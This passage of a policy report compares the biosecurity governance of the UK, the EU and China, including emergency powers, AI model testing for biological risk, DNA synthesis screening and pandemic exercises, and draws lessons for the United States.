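| Which law gives emergency powers? | Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 in England and Wales; Civil Contingencies Act 2004 for the whole UK | National laws; Regulations 2022/2371 and 2022/2372 for joint action | Biosecurity Law (in force since 2021); infectious disease and public health emergency laws |
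| Who tests AI models? | AI Security Institute, by agreement | Developers, by law; the Commission can check | Developers and state-backed laboratories; a regulator reviews public chatbots, mainly for content |
| Who controls DNA synthesis? | Suppliers and buyers, under voluntary guidance | National governments; a proposed law would make screening compulsory | Ministries control listed agents and equipment; any duty to screen ordinary orders is unclear |
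| What has been tried? | Exercise Pegasus (2025); hantavirus response (2026) | Joint vaccine purchases during COVID-19 | The Wuhan lockdown (2020) |

### Who is in charge

The UK's 2023 Biological Security Strategy covers natural, accidental and deliberate threats and aims to make the country resilient to them by 2030. By October 2024 the government had a lead minister, a senior official responsible for the strategy and a dedicated team in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, according to a statement reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2024).

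The UK's biological security strategy has 15 intended outcomes. The government's latest implementation report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), names a single lead for 13 of them. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the public health agency created in 2021, leads on surveillance and diagnostic tests. The defence ministry leads on microbial forensics, and the environment department leads on cleaning up contaminated sites.

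In the report, ministers say the government is on track to meet all its commitments for 2028, but they are assessing their own work. They had promised to expand a hospital sequencing project from 10 National Health Service (NHS) trusts to "up to 30". The report counts 18 sites as progress and moves the target of 30 to the following year. Even so, such a report lets outsiders notice the delay. In *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, Mauroni prefers the British strategy to both American ones and calls the US government "remarkably bad" at reports of this kind.

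The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) finds that most British resilience plans do not link up and that leadership is missing. These criticisms are not specific to biological security, since the committee also considered power cuts and cyberattacks. The report also finds that Britain's last antibiotic factory closed in 2025, which bears directly on an anthrax attack because anthrax is treated with antibiotics.

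A list of lead departments also goes out of date. The implementation report, published on 14 July 2026, made the science and technology department responsible for safe innovation, including DNA screening. Eight days later, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, the UK government announced in its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) that other departments would take over that department's work.

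In July 2024 Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK's COVID-19 Inquiry, recommended that the Cabinet Office, rather than a single lead department, run preparation for emergencies that affect the whole country. She also called for an independent statutory body to assess how well prepared the country was and advise on what to fix. In its reply, the government accepted that the UK "was not as prepared as it should have been", but it did not commit to creating the body. According to Westminster Brief's *Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a minister told Parliament in October 2025 that the Cabinet Office was taking a greater role in preparing for catastrophic risks. But the health department still leads on pandemics, according to Marsh's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, a paper for the board of NHS England.

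Ministers reasonably argue that they must answer for preparedness themselves, and a body that only inspected and advised would leave them in charge. Such a body could also have pointed out that 18 hospital sites is fewer than 30.

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) assesses each EU member state's preparedness plans every three years under Regulation 2022/2371, on serious cross-border threats to health. The regulation also requires governments to alert each other and the European Commission within 24 hours of learning of a serious threat that may cross borders. It covers threats of unknown origin, so governments don't have to establish whether an outbreak was deliberate before sending an alert.

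The EU treaties leave health services and national security to the member states. The Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a European Commission department set up in 2021, funds and buys medical countermeasures but has no authority over hospitals or police. Member states also run their own criminal investigations and intelligence services, so if the same engineered virus appeared in Lyon and Turin, French and Italian investigators could reach different conclusions about who released it.

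China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, covers epidemics, laboratories, biotechnology research, genetic data, bioterrorism and biological weapons in one statute. The Central National Security Commission, a Communist Party body, sets policy. Below it, a national coordination mechanism brings together the military and the ministries for health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs, and each province has its own version. On paper this is the clearest hierarchy of the three. But the commission publishes almost nothing about its meetings, so it is hard to know whether it settles disputes between ministries or only receives their reports.

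### Emergency powers

In England, the health secretary can close schools and shops nationwide before Parliament votes. Urgent regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 lapse after 28 days unless both houses approve them. The government used this power for the March 2020 lockdown, and the Court of Appeal upheld its use that December in a case brought by the businessman Simon Dolan. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, blocked CDC's eviction ban, finding that the agency had probably exceeded its authority.

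English officials normally need a magistrate's order to detain a named person, so someone outside the health service decides before the detention begins. In the American hantavirus case, the health secretary overruled the medical review.

The Civil Contingencies Act allows much broader regulations, but they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. No government has used that part of the act. In 2020 ministers instead took a separate coronavirus law through Parliament in a week. The government now plans to draft an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" in advance, which would give it legal options for different pathogens, according to National Health Executive, a trade magazine. Legislators can examine such a bill far more carefully before an outbreak than during one.

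The UK is also less centralised than it looks. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services and set their own public health restrictions, which often differed from England's in 2020. All four governments have endorsed the principles in the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026. However, the UK government says that the strategy is not a response plan and does not set out who would do what in a pandemic.

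The EU cannot quarantine anyone, but the Commission can declare an EU-wide public health emergency without waiting for the World Health Organization (WHO). Under Regulation 2022/2372, national governments can then vote for joint emergency measures on vaccines, drugs and equipment, for six months at a time. HERA also pays about €160 million a year to keep vaccine factories ready to make up to 325 million doses a year. Like the reserve proposed for American factories, these factories would be slow to supply everyone. Making two doses each for 450 million people would take almost three years.

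Chinese officials have the strongest containment powers. On 23 January 2020 they closed Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, within hours of announcing the decision. Early reporting was weaker. After SARS, China had built an electronic system for hospitals to report unusual diseases straight to the national authorities. But in December 2019 local officials discouraged doctors from raising the alarm, and in early January police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist who had warned colleagues.

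China revised its infectious disease law in 2025 to reward early reports and to protect people whose reports turn out to be wrong. A separate law on public health emergencies took effect that November. These changes are sensible, but doctors will weigh them against the case of Li Wenliang, whom police reprimanded in January 2020 for warning colleagues about the virus that causes COVID-19.

### Testing AI models

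Of the three, only the EU legally requires developers to test general-purpose models for biological risk. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in President Biden's revoked order. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks to assess. Most leading Western developers have signed it, but Meta has not.

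The duties began in August 2025. The act gave the Commission powers to enforce them from August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand access to a model and, as a last resort, order a developer to withdraw it. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook summer calls to action* describes 2026 amendments that revised the act's timetable; the deadlines mostly concern matters such as labelling deepfakes.

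The EU's AI Act leaves a large gap for biological design tools. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A tool that writes only DNA would normally fall outside that definition, however dangerous its output. Training Evo 2, one such tool, also took less computing power than the Act's systemic-risk threshold.

Britain relies on expertise instead of legal duties. Its AI Security Institute, founded by the government in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models with their developers' agreement. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that the institute is moving to the Cabinet Office, which would put the AI testers and the biological security team in the same department. In October 2026 the institute was evaluating the latest models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences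 against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers were also considering using a cybersecurity bill to set out how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses. Because that bill was written for hospital networks and power companies, it might not cover a chatbot that helped someone with a biological virus.

The British government is also spending on the defensive uses of AI. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces a non-profit laboratory that will work first on early detection and on faster vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million of the £300 million total. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed the rest, largely as computing and model credits, access and technical help. The laboratory will depend on two companies whose models another part of the government is supposed to judge. It should at least be free to use other companies'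 models and to publish unwelcome results.

In China, companies must register public chatbots with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment, which deals mostly with forbidden content. A national AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, lists the spread of knowledge about biological weapons as a risk, but it is only guidance. Chinese scientists test models for this risk. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, found weaknesses in the safeguards of both Chinese and American models and called for stronger DNA screening. It is not known whether a bad test result would stop a Chinese company from releasing a model.

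### Controlling DNA and laboratories

None of the three yet has a clear, general legal duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses every supplier and user in the country, regardless of who funds them, but it is voluntary. Officials have surveyed how many follow it. The implementation report gives no figures from the survey, and in it the government promises only to decide by mid-2027 whether screening should become law.

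Ministers may move faster than that. *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), an August Bloomberg report carried by The Star, describes one option as amending existing law to make suppliers check their customers and report suspicious requests.

British laboratories face stricter rules than many American ones. Anyone who works with genetically modified organisms in a laboratory must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, and anyone who holds listed dangerous pathogens must notify the Home Office. Privately funded laboratories have the same duties as universities, unlike in the United States.

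The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Suppliers would have to verify who their customers are and why they need "biotechnology products of concern", according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026). White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* adds that the rules would extend to benchtop synthesis machines and that an advisory group would watch for new risks, including those from AI models. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it can become law.

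The European Commission justifies its proposed Biotech Act partly on commercial grounds. It says that differing or missing national rules raise companies' costs and put careful suppliers at a disadvantage. This reasoning gives the EU a way to act on biosecurity through its power over trade, although member states control most health policy.

China's Biosecurity Law requires the state to trace important equipment and special biological agents, and bars individuals from buying or possessing items on the control list. Riskier biotechnology research needs approval or registration. The law does not specify how a DNA synthesis company must handle an ordinary order, so the company's duties depend largely on ministry rules and how officials apply them.

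There is little public evidence on whether China's Biosecurity Law has made laboratories safer. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou used expired disinfectant and let brucella, a bacterium that mainly infects livestock, escape in its exhaust air. More than 10,000 people tested positive. Local authorities eventually published the cause and the case numbers, and the company punished eight people. But the leak happened before the law, and Chinese agencies have published too little about inspections and penalties since then for outsiders to judge its effect.

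### What Britain has rehearsed

Exercise Pegasus was the largest pandemic rehearsal in British history. The imagined disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. The health department led the exercise with UKHSA on three days in September and October 2025, which simulated the virus's emergence, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the damage (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Thousands of people took part, from first responders to ministers. Organisers kept the details secret so that participants could not prepare their answers.

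Exercise Pegasus used an enterovirus, which was a clever choice because British planners had long concentrated on influenza. But the virus in the scenario had a natural origin, so the exercise did not test whether health officials and detectives could work on the same outbreak. Counterterrorism police and the military hold separate exercises for attacks. The British network of forensic laboratories has not yet held its planned exercise on a deliberate release, and does not expect to declare a basic working capability until 2027.

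The government used early findings from Pegasus in its pandemic strategy and planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). It has promised the full report for this winter. Publication matters because the government did not publish the report on the last big exercise, Cygnus in 2016, until October 2020, and officials had not carried out most of its recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. That report warned that the country could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. The Inquiry has since recommended a UK-wide exercise at least every three years, according to the Scottish Government's progress report.

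A hantavirus outbreak on the *Hondius* tested some of the same arrangements in 2026. UKHSA led the British response, sent a mobile laboratory to Saint Helena and traced contacts. Military medics parachuted onto the remote island of Tristan da Cunha. Officials also relied on the Biothreats Radar, a shared display of outbreak data that fourteen departments and agencies now use. The outbreak was small and involved a known virus and a passenger list, so it was much easier to handle than an attack would be.

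### What a federal country could copy

The United States could adopt the British reporting system without changing anyone's legal powers. The president could name one lead for each goal and publish a yearly report on which commitments were met and which were missed. Congress could require this report and ask GAO to check it, which would correct the main fault of the British version.

The EU's 27 member states, though sovereign, have accepted a legal duty to alert one another within a day, while American states still share most disease data with CDC voluntarily. Congress could not impose the same duty on state officials, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress may not order them to carry out a federal programme. It could instead make the duty a condition of federal grants, or place it directly on hospitals and laboratories.

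The Biotech Act is another precedent. The European Commission is using its power over the EU's common market to regulate DNA sales, and Congress has a similar power over commerce between states.

Other British advantages depend on central control. The NHS can put the same sequencing method into hospitals across the country and send the results to one national platform. At the participating sites, patients with severe respiratory illness got a diagnosis in an average of seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests. American hospitals have thousands of separate owners, and the closest equivalent to the NHS is the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs about 170 medical centres and could try the method without any state's permission. Its patients are mostly older men, so it would be poorly suited to detecting a disease that starts in schools.

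Nationwide closures would be harder for the United States to copy, because its health secretary cannot make rules for every school. More central power would not necessarily bring earlier warning either. China's government is more centralized, but it still lost weeks before locking down Wuhan.

### What every country needs from abroad

A country can detect an outbreak that begins elsewhere only if someone there reports it and shares samples. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines and drugs developed from them. Countries that supply a virus want a share of those products, while countries with large drug industries do not want to promise too much. The UK co-chaired the negotiations, which were still going on in July 2026. The United States left WHO in January 2026, so it needs separate arrangements to get the same information.

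Countries also need compatible screening of DNA orders. British ministers know that a national law would do little if a refused customer could order from a supplier abroad. Mehta and Hopkins describe parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and recommend aligning American rules with international ISO standards. A common standard would let a supplier pass one test for several markets. Sharing warnings about refused customers would also help, but privacy law and commercial secrecy make that harder.

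The rules against biological weapons are weakest when a country breaks them. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, a report on a 2025 workshop of about 25 experts, finds that the Biological Weapons Convention predates current AI and is poorly suited to its risks. The experts suggested that willing countries start with shared standards and named contact points. According to the British implementation report, the convention's members have provisionally agreed on most of a set of proposals to strengthen it, but disputes remain ahead of a 2027 review conference. The UK pays to train experts for the UN Secretary-General's investigation mechanism.

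Governments can sometimes build a joint case without that mechanism. The UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands concluded from biological samples that Russia had used the toxin epibatidine to poison the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024. They took the finding to the bodies for the chemical and biological weapons treaties. A finding shared by five governments is harder to dismiss than a finding from one. But these governments had samples from a known victim, and they would have had much less to analyse after an outbreak in a country that refused to share samples.
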